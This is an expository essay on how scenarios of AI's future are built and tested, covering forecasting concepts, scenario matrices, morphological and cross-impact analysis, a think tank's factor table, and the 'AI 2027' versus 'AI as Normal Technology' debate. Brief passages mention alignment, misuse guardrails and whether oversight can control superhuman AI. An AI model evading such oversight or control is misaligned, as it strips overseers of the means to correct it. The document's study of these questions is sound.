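# Methods for constructing and testing scenarios of AI futures

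## What scenarios are and what about them can be tested

A scenario of AI's future is a detailed account of how artificial intelligence and its effects on society might develop over some years or decades. Governments, companies and researchers write scenarios to prepare for events they cannot predict with confidence, such as a sudden rise in what AI systems can do, a long stall, or large job losses. Military planners and an oil company developed the methods before AI policy existed. People who write about AI now use the same methods and face the same long-running dispute over whether events can prove a scenario wrong.

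### Scenario, forecast, projection

*Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2019) collected 77 published definitions, counted the words in them, and found a good deal of agreement, although scholars of planning have complained for decades that nobody agrees on what a scenario is. In the paper's synthesis, a scenario concerns the future and forces outside its users' control, is possible and plausible, takes the form of a story, and belongs to a set whose members differ in meaningful ways. The causal content of the story matters most for testing. A *scenario* is an internally consistent account of a possible course of events, with causes as well as outcomes. A *scenario set* is the group of scenarios that its makers offer together as covering the futures that matter.

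A *forecast* is a claim about a stated observable at a stated date, with a probability attached. For example, a forecaster might assign a probability of 0.7 to some AI system completing, before the end of 2028, at least half of a fixed list of software tasks that each take a skilled person a month. The choice of observable can greatly change the forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

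A *projection* is a calculation of what follows if stated conditions hold. For example, if the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. This is arithmetic, so events cannot refute it. Adding the claim that the doubling will continue turns the projection into a forecast, which can be tested against events. Readers often treat projections and forecasts as the same thing, and authors do not always correct them.

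Scenarios also differ in purpose. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson, Höjer and colleagues, 2006) sorts them by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. These types are usually called predictive, explorative and normative, respectively. Börjeson and colleagues include predictive work because many practitioners do, but they concede that some of the earliest scenario writers would have refused to call it a scenario.

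Most published AI scenarios are, at least officially, explorative. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, describes five futures that range from a new "AI winter" (a collapse of progress and investment) to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI at a runaway pace. A normative scenario starts with a desired outcome and sets out the steps that would lead to it. For example, a health service might want AI to read most of its scans by 2035 with no rise in missed cancers. Projects often mix these aims. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) describes a practice of mapping how a technology may develop, looking for risks and benefits early, and then devising strategies towards a desirable future.

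A scenario's purpose determines how it can fail. A predictive scenario fails if what it predicts does not happen. An explorative scenario fails only if its course of events was never possible, and a normative scenario fails if someone takes the steps it describes and misses the target.

### Where the practice came from

Herman Kahn, a physicist who worked at RAND until 1961, brought scenarios into planning. *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures* (Farber and Lakhtakia, 2008) describes how he used them to think through how a nuclear war might begin and what would follow, at a time when analysts tended to assess probabilities and compute a best expected outcome. The word came from the film business, where "screenplay" had replaced it, and Kahn reportedly liked it because it emphasized storytelling more than forecasting. Royal Dutch Shell adopted the method in the 1970s under planner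 Pierre Wack. Shell's earlier forecasting system had looked six years ahead and assumed more of the same, but a study looking ahead to 2000 had persuaded the company that it could no longer count on a predictable oil market. In the 1980s, former Shell employees founded a consultancy, Global Business Network, and developed a cheaper version for managers with less time and smaller strategy budgets. This version became the two-axis matrix, which is now close to the standard method.

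Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde (2022), in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, illustrate the matrix with an invented company that mines rare-earth metals for car batteries and wants to know its value in five years. The planners list the forces relevant to the question, group them into causal clusters, and keep the two important factors they find most uncertain, which are the number of electric cars sold and the interest rate. They give each factor two extreme but plausible values, 20 million or 100 million for car sales and −2% or 15% for the interest rate. The four combinations form the quadrants of the matrix, and the planners write one story for each.

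### Two routes to a scenario

The *dialectical* approach starts from disagreement. The scenario builder sets out opposing worldviews, connected sets of assumptions about how AI and society work that lead people to interpret the same data differently. For example, one camp may hold that AI will spread at the pace institutions change, as electricity did, and another that AI systems will soon speed up AI research itself. The scenario builder makes each side's assumptions explicit and examines where they conflict. This should produce *cruxes*, questions whose answers would bring the two camps closer to agreement.

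The *deductive* approach starts from an explicit theory. The scenario builder adds starting conditions, such as the computing power available today, and works out what the theory implies for later years. *Mapping Possibilities* (2023), a University of Turku blog post about the future of science, recommends doing this with several competing theories and comparing the results to get a better sense of how wide the range of possible futures is. The comparison also shows where the theories' predictions differ, and later observations on those points can support one theory and count against another.

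In the sense that matters for testing, a deductive scenario is derived from a stated theory and starting conditions. Planners also call the two-axis matrix "deductive" because they fix the axes first and work out the four stories from them, but the axes come from a group's judgement and need not rest on a theory. Derbyshire and colleagues, following the scenario scholar Wilkinson, use a related term in another sense when they divide planners into "deductivists" and "constructivists", who disagree about whether probabilities belong in scenario work, among other things.

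### What a claim forbids

Karl Popper proposed falsifiability as what separates science from non-science. Virmajoki (2026), in *The shining*, counts this among several grand criteria that failed to fit the variety of actual sciences. Falsifiability may well have failed as a definition of science, but it remains useful for examining a single claim, because applying it means identifying which observable outcomes the claim rules out.

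A claim about the future can be tested only if it rules out some identifiable outcome. "AI will profoundly change work" is too vague to do this, whereas "Unemployment in the United States will exceed 8% in December 2029" rules out every figure of 8% or less. Narrowing the forecast to between 8% and 9% rules out more figures and so makes it more likely to be wrong. Saying that AI "may" or "could" cause mass unemployment by 2029 removes that risk, because the statement is compatible even with full employment in 2029.

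A single forecast with a probability of 0.8 is consistent with either outcome, since the unlikely one should happen a fifth of the time. But if only fifty of a hundred independent forecasts at 0.8 come true, the forecaster's probabilities were almost certainly wrong. Scoring rules, which are formulas for grading probabilities against outcomes, make that judgement exact.

A detailed scenario contains many claims, and this defeats any attempt to call the whole thing true or false. Suppose that a scenario makes ten independent claims and that each has a probability of 0.8. The probability that all ten come true is

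0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107.

If an author correctly assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of ten claims, they should expect eight to hold. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten hold is only 0.107, so the complete story should fail about nine times in ten. Independence is a strong assumption, since events in a story cause one another, and if the ten claims all held or failed together, the joint probability would be 0.8. But the joint probability is also 0.107 without independence if each step has a probability of 0.8 given that all the earlier steps have happened.

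Grading whole stories also rewards authors for being vague. A scenario with only two such claims comes true with probability 0.64, six times as often as the detailed one, because its author has committed to less. Judged as a whole, an informative scenario will normally turn out false.

*Musings on scenario forecasting and AI*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, describes public arguments in which one side presents a specific disaster and the other a specific happy ending. Each side can easily refute the other's story, but doing so doesn't show how bad outcomes compare with good ones across the whole range of possibilities.

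### Four things to test

*Single claims* are the easiest part of a scenario to test. A reader can assign each claim a date and a probability, then check the claims one by one. Authors seldom supply the probabilities, so someone else often has to, and the result then reflects that person's reading as well as the author's text.

*The theory behind the claims* is harder to test, because a theory yields observable predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, which are premises from outside the theory. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine thesis, which Virmajoki sums up as the dependence of hypotheses on background assumptions. Take the theory that AI systems able to do research will speed up AI progress. To get a dated prediction from it, one must also assume that companies will put those systems to work on research and that enough computing power will be available. If progress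 does not speed up, a defender of the theory can say there was too little computing power, and may be right. This defence carries more weight if the defender wrote down the assumption about computing power, and a way to check it, before the prediction failed. A correct prediction gives little support to a theory if every rival theory implied the same thing.

*The coverage of the set* is whether the actual course of events resembles any of its scenarios. A set can fail to cover the outcome even if nobody claimed that any one scenario was likely. It can also cover the outcome too easily. In the mining company's matrix, every combination of car sales and interest rates between the extremes falls in some quadrant, so the grid will almost always contain the outcome. But the planners would still have missed what mattered if the company's value depended on a new battery that needs no rare earths.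 Coverage therefore depends on relevance judgements, the decisions about which factors to include. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a further problem for sets built from expert opinion. It argues that four AI scenarios derived from expert forecasts may describe clusters of expert opinion accurately but predict only as well as the experts do.

*The effect on users* is what many planners care about most. Wack wanted Shell's managers to change their assumptions about how the oil market worked, and Peter Schwartz, another Shell planner, wrote that the aim was better decisions and not an accurate picture of tomorrow. By this standard, a scenario can succeed even if it doesn't come true. For example, a story about an AI-enabled cyberattack on a power grid might lead an operator to harden its systems, so that no attack gets through. Showing such an effect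 would require comparing the decisions of people who used the scenarios with those of similar people who did not. The method instead became famous through two case studies of Shell and the oil crises. Derbyshire and colleagues note that writers still cite these as proof that scenarios work, and Wack, who ran the exercise, wrote both. According to Crawford's *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*, Wack remarked on leaving Shell that managers' mental maps were among the hardest things to change.

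### Plausibility against probability

Many planners reject the first of these tests, the checking of single claims, because they think scenarios are not meant to be judged that way. Kahn insisted to critics that a scenario is not a tool for prediction, and that an unrealistic scenario is a reason to fault that scenario, not the method. Current work on AI often treats scenarios the same way. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, analysed short stories by 119 EU residents about how generative AI might harm the news environment five years later. They told the writers that good scenarios were creative, specific, believable and plausible, and did not include whether the events would later occur among the criteria. The best tenth of the stories earned a bonus.

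Shell avoided assigning probabilities to its scenarios partly because doing so presupposes a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes. The probabilities must add up to one, so if the list omits a possibility that nobody has imagined, the listed outcomes together receive too much probability. Adding an entry for "something else" accounts for the missing probability but gives planners nothing specific to plan for.

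Derbyshire and colleagues add that a probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. They borrow an example in which a woman is invited to bet on tennis matches. She knows everything about the players in one match and judges them equal, but she knows nothing about the players in another. She gives each player a 50% chance in both matches, yet she might reasonably bet on the first and decline the second. Most questions about AI twenty years from now look more like the second match. They propose ranking uncertain factors by how much relevant evidence there is about each, without assigning probabilities.

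Critics reply that advising someone to act on a scenario requires a judgment about its likelihood. Suppose a government can spend $10 million on preparations that would avert a $10 billion loss if a certain AI scenario came about. Judged by expected loss, the spending is worthwhile if the scenario's probability exceeds 10 million divided by 10 billion, or one in a thousand. An adviser who recommends the spending need not know the probability but must believe it is above that threshold, because otherwise the same reasoning would justify preparing for any disaster someone can describe.

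In the RAND review, Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should plan for AI scenarios as defence planners plan for a conflict over Taiwan. Those planners choose contingencies that are plausible, consequential and demanding, without waiting for agreement on how likely each one is. The argument is sound against people who want a precise probability before they act. But calling a contingency plausible means judging it likely enough to consider, and governments that cannot afford to prepare for every contingency still have to compare them in some way.

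The matrix method also has a likelihood judgement built into it. Planners choose "extreme yet plausible" values, and Derbyshire and colleagues acknowledge that the width of the band affects how likely the outcome is to fall outside it. Planners who set the limits at 20 and 100 million cars are judging that 5 million isn't worth a scenario. Others can check that judgement only if the planners state it. *Rise of the futurists* (2020), from the Washington think tank Brookings, warns that mental shortcuts, such as anchoring on a first figure, distort how people commission, use and assess scenarios, whether they think in probabilities or possibilities.

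Planners do not need to rank the scenarios in a set if a policy does well in all of them, which is why CFG recommends testing policies against a range of futures. This approach depends on how well the set covers the possible futures, since the policy may still fail in one that was left out. It also does not settle the choice when a policy does well in some scenarios and badly in others, and most hard choices about AI are likely to be of this kind.

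"Plausible" has no settled meaning. Spaniol and Rowland describe a tradition in which a scenario must be believable enough for readers to think with it. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) instead requires enough evidence that the events could occur. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, use the word for the strength and direction of the available evidence, and state that it is not a probability estimate. These definitions can conflict, because readers may believe a familiar story about AI that has no evidence behind it and doubt a strange one that is well supported. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, tentatively suggest that the field could drop some of its old distinctions between plausibility and probability. When scenarios carry advice,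 authors could start by stating how unlikely a future would have to be before they left it out.

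## Choosing the question, the factors and the actors

Before writing any stories, a scenario team decides what is relevant. It settles the question and the time span, lists the factors that might matter, cuts the list, decides which states each remaining factor can take, picks the actors, and chooses whom to consult. Each decision excludes some possible futures, and readers of the finished scenarios rarely see which ones.

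### The ingredients of a statement about the future

Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, argues that no team can avoid such decisions. Nobody has data from the future, so every statement about it rests on present knowledge, assumptions that fill gaps in that knowledge, values, and decisions about what is relevant. Suppose a team writes that by 2035 AI will have halved the price of legal advice and that poorer people will gain most. The team knows today's prices and the error rates of today's systems, and it assumes that courts will keep accepting documents drafted with AI. Its choice to look at prices and poorer clients, and to ignore the jobs of junior lawyers, reflects a view about what matters. Another team with the same knowledge could describe a different future without making a mistake, and more data alone would not show which team had looked at the right thing. *Technology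 Futures*, published by acatech, Germany's academy of engineering, concludes that authors should disclose the values, agendas and interests behind their work.

Grunwald, in *The epistemological status and cognitive limits of technology assessment*, also considers which claims about a technology's consequences are falsifiable. Claims that a technology will achieve its purpose are, since trials could show, for example, that an AI system misses more tumours than radiologists do. Claims about whether people will need or accept a technology are falsifiable only if the forecast doesn't change what people do. A forecast that patients will refuse AI diagnosis may persuade hospitals not to offer it, and then nobody learns whether patients would have refused. Claims about options that nobody chose can never be checked.

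Grunwald concludes that people must rely on good reasons instead of proven reliability, because they have to decide before the outcome is known. A fortune-teller may turn out to be right, but nobody can examine her reasons beforehand. He also thinks falsification is of little practical use in this field, since each technology is a one-off case and nobody sets aside time or money for testing hypotheses. This objection fits AI less well, because developers release new systems several times a year and many claims about them can be checked while the scenarios are still in use. But his point about reasons applies directly to relevance judgements, since a reader can assess a decision to drop a factor only if the team publishes its reason.

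### The question, the time span and the boundary

The question largely determines which factors a team will consider. In the OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) ask how far AI capabilities could advance by 2030. Their four scenarios differ in one factor, whether progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They rate the AI systems in each scenario from 1 to 5 on nine OECD indicators, such as language, problem solving and physical manipulation. They don't use adoption by companies, unemployment or relations between governments to distinguish the scenarios, because their question is about capabilities.

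Even for this narrow question, nine indicators with five levels each allow 5⁹ = 1,953,125 capability profiles. The paper presents only four main scenarios and eight variants, with names such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI". The main scenarios assume that AI capabilities broadly move together, and the variants relax this assumption in a few places.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also covers AI up to 2030 but addresses a different question. The office advises the British government and wanted scenarios that any department could use to test its policies, so it chose six factors: capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. A minister worried about unemployment would get much more from these scenarios than from the OECD's.

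The time span determines which factors can vary. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, so a team can treat their number as nearly fixed over two years but not over twenty. A factor can also stop being uncertain while the team is still working. CFG, the Brussels think tank, worked on its five scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025, and its initial list of factors included the American presidential election of November 2024.

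A team must also decide what counts as the technology. Stahl calls this the "problem of relevant description" in *What Future?*, an information systems paper. His example is ambient intelligence, or computers that blend into their surroundings, such as a refrigerator that orders missing food. An engineer might describe the sensors, a retailer the sale of milk, and a privacy lawyer the data about the household. All these descriptions can be valid, but they support different conclusions. For example, a reader could not tell from a list of sensors that an insurer might want to buy the household's eating records. The problem is worse for a technology that hardly exists yet, because there are few actual uses to check a description against.

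The term "AI" is equally broad and can mean a trained model, an agent with tools and a budget, or a hospital in which staff and agents share the work. Stahl rejects technological determinism, the view that a technology's effects on society follow from the technology itself. If he is right, deriving an unemployment rate from the OECD's capability scores also requires assumptions about employers, workers and laws.

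### From a long list to two axes

To build a two-axis matrix, as in the earlier mining company example, planners reduce a long list of factors to two. *N-Factorial Scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a standard eight-stage version of the method from a textbook by Wright and Cairns. In this version, participants list driving forces, first alone and then together, and sort them into clusters. They then place the clusters on a chart of impact against uncertainty and choose the two that rank highest on both.

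Suppose a labour ministry does this for office work in 2035. The ageing of the workforce will matter greatly but is fairly predictable, so it can go into all four stories. The design of office software is uncertain but makes little difference. The ministry might choose the reliability of AI agents as one axis and the law on who pays for their mistakes as the other. A ministry concerned with tax revenue could rank the same clusters differently, because a factor's impact depends on the question being asked.

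Twelve clusters give 66 possible pairs of axes, and the matrix uses one. Groups that rank clusters one at a time never compare these pairs, so the two highest-ranked clusters may be closely related. Wright and Cairns suggest checking whether all four combinations of the chosen factors are plausible. If one isn't, the factors aren't independent, and the group should merge them and add the next-ranked factor. For example, a group that chose AI capability and AI adoption might decide that very weak systems would never spread to every workplace.

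Roth and colleagues object that factor C enters the design only as a substitute. A third factor may matter as much as the first two, but the matrix has no place for it. If writers mention it in the stories, they have to pick one of its outcomes for each quadrant, and readers never see that quadrant with the other outcome.

### Working with more than two factors

*Morphological analysis* starts from a table with one column for each factor and the factor's possible states listed underneath. Choosing one state from each column gives a combination, which serves as the outline of a scenario. Ten factors with three states each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, too many to read. The planners therefore check whether each pair of states from different columns can coexist. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair of factors has nine pairs of states, so the whole table requires 405 judgements. For example,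 the planners might decide that a strict worldwide cap on computing power for training AI cannot coexist with tenfold growth in the largest training runs. Ruling out that pair removes the 6,561 combinations that contain it, a ninth of the total.

Checking factors in pairs misses conflicts among three. A government can do any two of cutting taxes, raising spending and borrowing less, but it will struggle to do all three. Planners may also rule out a pair as "inconsistent" because its two parts contradict each other by definition, or only because they think the combination is unlikely, which they may be wrong about.

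The Government Office for Science used this method for its original scenarios in 2023, along with workshops and advice from more than 70 experts. It had five factors at the time, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Checking every outcome against every other left 13 combinations. The experts then voted for the five scenarios they found most diverse and informative. Nobody had found the other eight implausible or incoherent, so their absence isn't evidence against them.

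*Cross-impact analysis* brings in likelihoods. The planners give each event a probability and then estimate how the probability would change if each of the other events happened. Suppose they put the chance that AI automates most AI research by 2032 at 0.3, and the chance of a state-led AI race between the United States and China at 0.4. They also think that automated research would raise the chance of a race to 0.7. The probability that both happen is then 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, compared with 0.12 if the two were independent. These figures also fix the chance of a race without automated research:

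(0.4 − 0.21) / 0.7 ≈ 0.27.

If the planners had separately estimated this at 0.5, their estimates would contradict one another and they would have to revise at least one. With many events, a computer can simulate the whole table repeatedly and count which combinations come up most often. But twelve events require 12 × 11 = 132 judgements about how one event affects another, and for AI most of these would be guesses. Roth and colleagues add that computerised methods of this kind have remained black boxes to many scenario planners.

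Their own design needs only pen and paper. They turn each factor into a yes-or-no question whose answers exclude each other and cover every case. A scenario is then a row of ones and zeros. Three factors give eight rows, from 000 to 111, and each further factor doubles the number.

Roth and colleagues apply the design to a published matrix about digital transformation. One axis runs from laissez-faire to proactive public policy, and the other from managing business processes to managing through community and collaboration. They argue that the ends of each axis aren't true opposites, since an economy could have both or neither. Treating the four ends as separate factors, each present or absent, gives 16 combinations. The original matrix shows four of these and omits the other 12 without comment, including the one in which all four factors are present. In the *null scenario*, none of the chosen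 factors plays a key role. Roth and colleagues compare it to the null hypothesis in statistics and value it as a reminder that the whole list of factors may be wrong.

The yes-or-no design covers every case partly because its categories are broad. "Not proactive" describes both a government that ignores AI and one that lacks the staff to act, and a scenario writer still has to choose between them. Matters of degree, such as unemployment, also need a threshold before they fit the format. The design is more useful for finding what an existing matrix omits than for deciding what to put in a new one.

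### How CFG arrived at five scenarios

CFG has published an unusually full account of its choices. Its team first listed factors that could materially change high-stakes decisions about AI policy, investment or research. CFG reports 25 such factors, but its tables name only 22. The team then narrowed the list to nine, aiming for factors that were as causally independent of one another as possible.

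| Factor | What counts as "yes" |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably complete well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paid jobs |
| Automated AI research | Agents can make AI research and development at least three times faster |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards prevent large-scale misuse, such as an attack that kills over a million people |
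| Scalable alignment | A known method ensures that AI systems share their developer's goals even when people can no longer judge the systems' work |
| Narrow US lead | The top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations |
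| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects to win an AI race |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, China and the EU, restrict the development of advanced AI |

CFG dropped ten of the other factors as "upstream", meaning they mattered mainly by influencing factors further along the causal chain. For example, a public backlash would make a safety agreement more likely. CFG dropped three as "downstream", including an AI-driven rise in American unemployment of at least five percentage points. It reasoned that job losses depend largely on how autonomous AI systems are, which the factor for automated research partly captures.

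The Government Office for Science made the opposite decision about jobs. After comments from peer reviewers, its 2026 update separated labour displacement from adoption, to distinguish how widely people use AI from how AI affects employment. Two of its scenarios have the same trajectory of AI capability, but in one the labour market adapts and creates many new roles, while in the other most tasks no longer need people and job losses are widespread. CFG's stories discuss work, but it did not make employment a separate factor that could vary independently. CFG's reason is at least a testable causal claim. If countries with similar access to AI had very different job losses, the autonomy of the systems would explain less than CFG assumed.

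Nine yes-or-no factors give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. CFG removed those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and published four exclusions.

It excluded a US–China race without automated AI research, on the grounds that AI would probably not become a national security priority without the rapid gains such research would bring. But governments might start racing years before anyone automates AI research, because they expect it to happen.

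CFG also excluded futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. It says such a future is not unlikely, but left it out because misuse matters more for policy. This is a serious omission for anyone using the scenarios to decide whether to restrict open models, since the set leaves out the cases in which a restriction would do the most harm. The published set does include a benign future with widely used open models, although companies there release mainly older or smaller ones. The code CFG prints for this exclusion also appears to be a mistake. It pairs open models with failed guardrails, which would remove the misuse cases CFG wanted to keep.

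CFG also excludes the combination of a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead and no international agreement. This makes sense under the table's definitions, since an American developer a year ahead of everyone is also a year ahead of China. But CFG's explanation describes the narrow lead as at least a year, and by that wording a clear front-runner is compatible with a narrow lead.

Finally, CFG removed worlds that have neither automated research nor scalable alignment, because alignment matters less when AI is less capable. That reason justifies ignoring the alignment factor in such worlds rather than removing them, so CFG probably meant to merge the cases with and without scalable alignment. Taken literally, the exclusion would remove the row of nine zeros, in which none of the listed developments happens.

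If these were the only exclusions, 210 of the 512 combinations would remain. The team reduced these to ten narratives by grouping similar combinations and discussing which groups were "must-haves". It wanted no more than about ten so as not to overwhelm readers. CFG explains this reduction with one worked example, the race between the US and China. The published set has five scenarios with two endings each, and CFG presents them by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised or decentralised.

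A factor that a team drops from its table can still appear in a story. CFG classed a Chinese move against Taiwan as upstream, but its "Hot War" ending includes an invasion of Taiwan.

### The actors and the advisers

The nine factors also show which actors CFG considered decisive. Three factors name the United States and China, and the EU appears only as a party to the safety agreement. No factor covers whether India or a Gulf state might build a leading model, although the stories mention other countries.

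The Government Office for Science deliberately left policy interventions by the British government out of its scenarios, so that departments can add their own policies and see how they perform. This approach suits a country that buys most of its advanced AI from abroad. An American team could hardly do the same, because US government decisions help determine how fast AI develops and who gets access to it.

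CFG's own staff chose the factors and decided what to cut. Starting in September 2024, 20 outside experts then commented on drafts. The process borrowed from the Delphi method, in which experts give opinions in several rounds and can revise them. CFG had assumed that an AI race would end in open conflict, but it added an ending with a long, tense stand-off after experts argued that states might act more cautiously. To keep commercial interests out, CFG barred people with direct industry ties, which also excluded those who know most about unreleased systems. Most of the listed advisers work on AI policy, forecasting or security, and none comes from a trade union or an employers' association. CFG acknowledges that some perspectives may be underrepresented.

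Several advisers also write AI scenarios. They include Hobbs and Docherty, who drafted the OECD paper, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. CFG also drew early ideas about which factors to track from a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Agreement among these projects that a factor matters is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams would be.

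Recruiting advisers from outside such circles is difficult. Selin, in *Negotiating Plausibility*, describes NanoFutures, a project at Arizona State University that wrote short descriptions of future nanotechnology products for public debate. The team narrowed the field using its research centre's 2007–2008 theme of human identity, enhancement and biology. It took ideas from scientific papers, popular science and science fiction, then asked scientists whether each product was possible and whether the description captured what was interesting about the technology. A mass mailing recruited too few scientists. Most of those who took part already knew the centre or had worked on science policy, and Selin admits that personal contacts mattered a great deal. The scientists who judged the descriptions were therefore already inclined to accept the project's view of what was relevant.

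Stahl recommends involving the people whom a technology will affect while the team is still framing the problem. They have local knowledge that experts lack, and their involvement makes later decisions more legitimate. For example, a nurse might point out that a diagnostic system will fail on a ward where nobody has time to enter the data, a factor that AI forecasters could easily miss. Stahl also acknowledges that articulate participants can dominate, interest groups can take over the discussion, and the group may not even agree on what its disagreements are. He cites earlier research which found that public participation rarely produces unforeseen results. Roth and colleagues quote a similar complaint about scenario workshops, that giving many people equal input tends to pull the results towards the average and produce little that is new.

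## Building scenarios from opposed worldviews

In the 1960s, planning staff at large companies would bring managers one recommended plan, and the managers could not easily see which assumptions it depended on. Richard Mason, a management scholar, proposed in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969) that managers should see two opposed plans debated. He drew on the philosopher C. West Churchman, who had adapted Hegel's idea that understanding grows out of conflict between opposed positions.

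### How the procedure works

Mason's procedure starts with the plan an organisation already favours and the data behind it. The planners identify the assumptions that must be true for those data to support the plan. They then write a credible rival plan based on contrary assumptions. Advocates of the two plans debate in front of the managers, and each has to interpret all the data, including those that favour the other plan. The managers then form their own view, which may differ from both plans.

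Unlike in an ordinary debate, both sides must explain the same data. Suppose one side predicts that AI will transform office work and cites rising sales of AI software, while the other predicts little change and cites flat productivity. Listeners can't tell whether they disagree about the facts or about what the facts mean. If both sides have to explain both figures, the optimist may say that productivity gains come some time after investment, and the sceptic may say that firms buy software their staff hardly use. A researcher could then check how much the staff use it.

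*On Strategic Assumption-Making* (Mitroff and Emshoff, 1979) added a way to find the assumptions behind a plan. Planners list everyone whose behaviour could make the plan succeed or fail, then ask what they are assuming about each person or group. For example, planners who want AI to read a hospital's scans might be assuming that radiologists will trust it and insurers will pay for it. They then rate how much the plan depends on each assumption and how sure they are of it. The debate concentrates on the important assumptions they are unsure of.

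For AI scenarios, worldviews take the place of the plans. The scenario builder works out what would happen if each worldview were right, and ends with either a list of cruxes or a synthesis, which is a new account that explains the data better than either side did. Only events can settle a dispute about AI's future, whereas managers can end a dispute between plans by choosing one.

### Two accounts of AI from April 2025

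Two works from April 2025 have become the usual pair in arguments about where AI is heading. The first, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a detailed story in which AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027. Their abilities then grow explosively, the United States and China race each other, and AI takes over most cognitive work by 2028. It predicts that within a decade superhuman AI will change the world more than the Industrial Revolution did.

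*AI 2027* illustrates its authors' worldview and is not quite their best guess. Co-author Eli Lifland said in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted to write the most plausible story it could at that level of detail, and that a specific story can be useful even if it is unlikely. When the team published the scenario, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top humans at virtually everything was 2028, and Lifland's and co-author Thomas Larsen's were 2031. An uneventful 2027 would therefore not necessarily refute their worldview.

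Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity and the internet in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. In a slide presentation of the same title, Narayanan separates four stages: new methods, products, early adoption, and adaptation. A model that can write code belongs to the first stage, and a company that reorganises itself around such models has reached the last. In a later guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, he and Kapoor say their core claim is almost tautological: AI capabilities affect society through a long causal chain, and people can intervene at many points along it.

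Readers soon treated the two teams as opponents, though neither had written its work as a reply to the other. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, then answered the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The exchange lets us list each side's assumptions.

| Subject | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | AI that automates AI research will soon produce far more capable AI | Barriers outside the systems limit their power, however good their design |
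| Diffusion | The most aggressive adopters set the pace | Learning, reorganisation and law set the pace |
| Control | Oversight works near human level, and after that AI must share human goals | Auditing, monitoring and ordinary security can suffice |
| Foresight | Dated scenarios are useful | People can usefully anticipate only the next stage |

### Self-improvement and the speed of learning

The AI Futures Project regards self-improvement as the central disagreement. It expects that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop in which it improves its own successors, and it has also built a quantitative model for this claim. The resulting systems would make most current estimates of AI's limits irrelevant.

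Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, because they don't think their thesis depends on it. In their view, AI's benefits and harms come when people deploy it, and faster research would not remove the barriers to deployment. They also doubt that the loop is close. The number of AI papers doubles in under two years, but researchers concentrate on popular ideas, and one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of a decade. They expect AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, without a single moment of takeoff. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect such a moment either. Its curves become very steep but have no jumps, so the two sides disagree about the speed of progress.

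A more useful disagreement concerns how AI learns tasks where mistakes can cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could expand each round of testing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limit in other consequential work. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay shows only that current AI needs too much data. Researchers could come close to testing this disagreement by recording how much real-world practice each new generation of systems needs to reach a fixed standard.

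The reply works less well for knowledge that nobody has yet. Narayanan and Kapoor give the examples of drug testing and economic policy, where finding out what works requires experiments on people, which societies restrict. The AI Futures Project points to the hundreds of millions of conversations that ChatGPT has every day, but these are not controlled trials, and a system that learned from them very efficiently might still not know whether a new drug was safe.

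### Diffusion

Both sides discuss the same survey, which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor note that most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Personal computers reached only 20% of adults in three years, but they cost far more than a chatbot. The AI Futures Project thinks hours are the wrong measure, noting that people spend a few minutes a week on Amazon and that an official could get a whole tariff policy from a chatbot in one session.

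The two sides also looked at different institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor had examined about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, in fields such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also cite a hospital tool for detecting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases. The AI Futures Project responds with surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures include anyone who has used a tool at all, so they don't rebut the objection that most people use AI very little. They do show that professionals can adopt AI without waiting for their employers.

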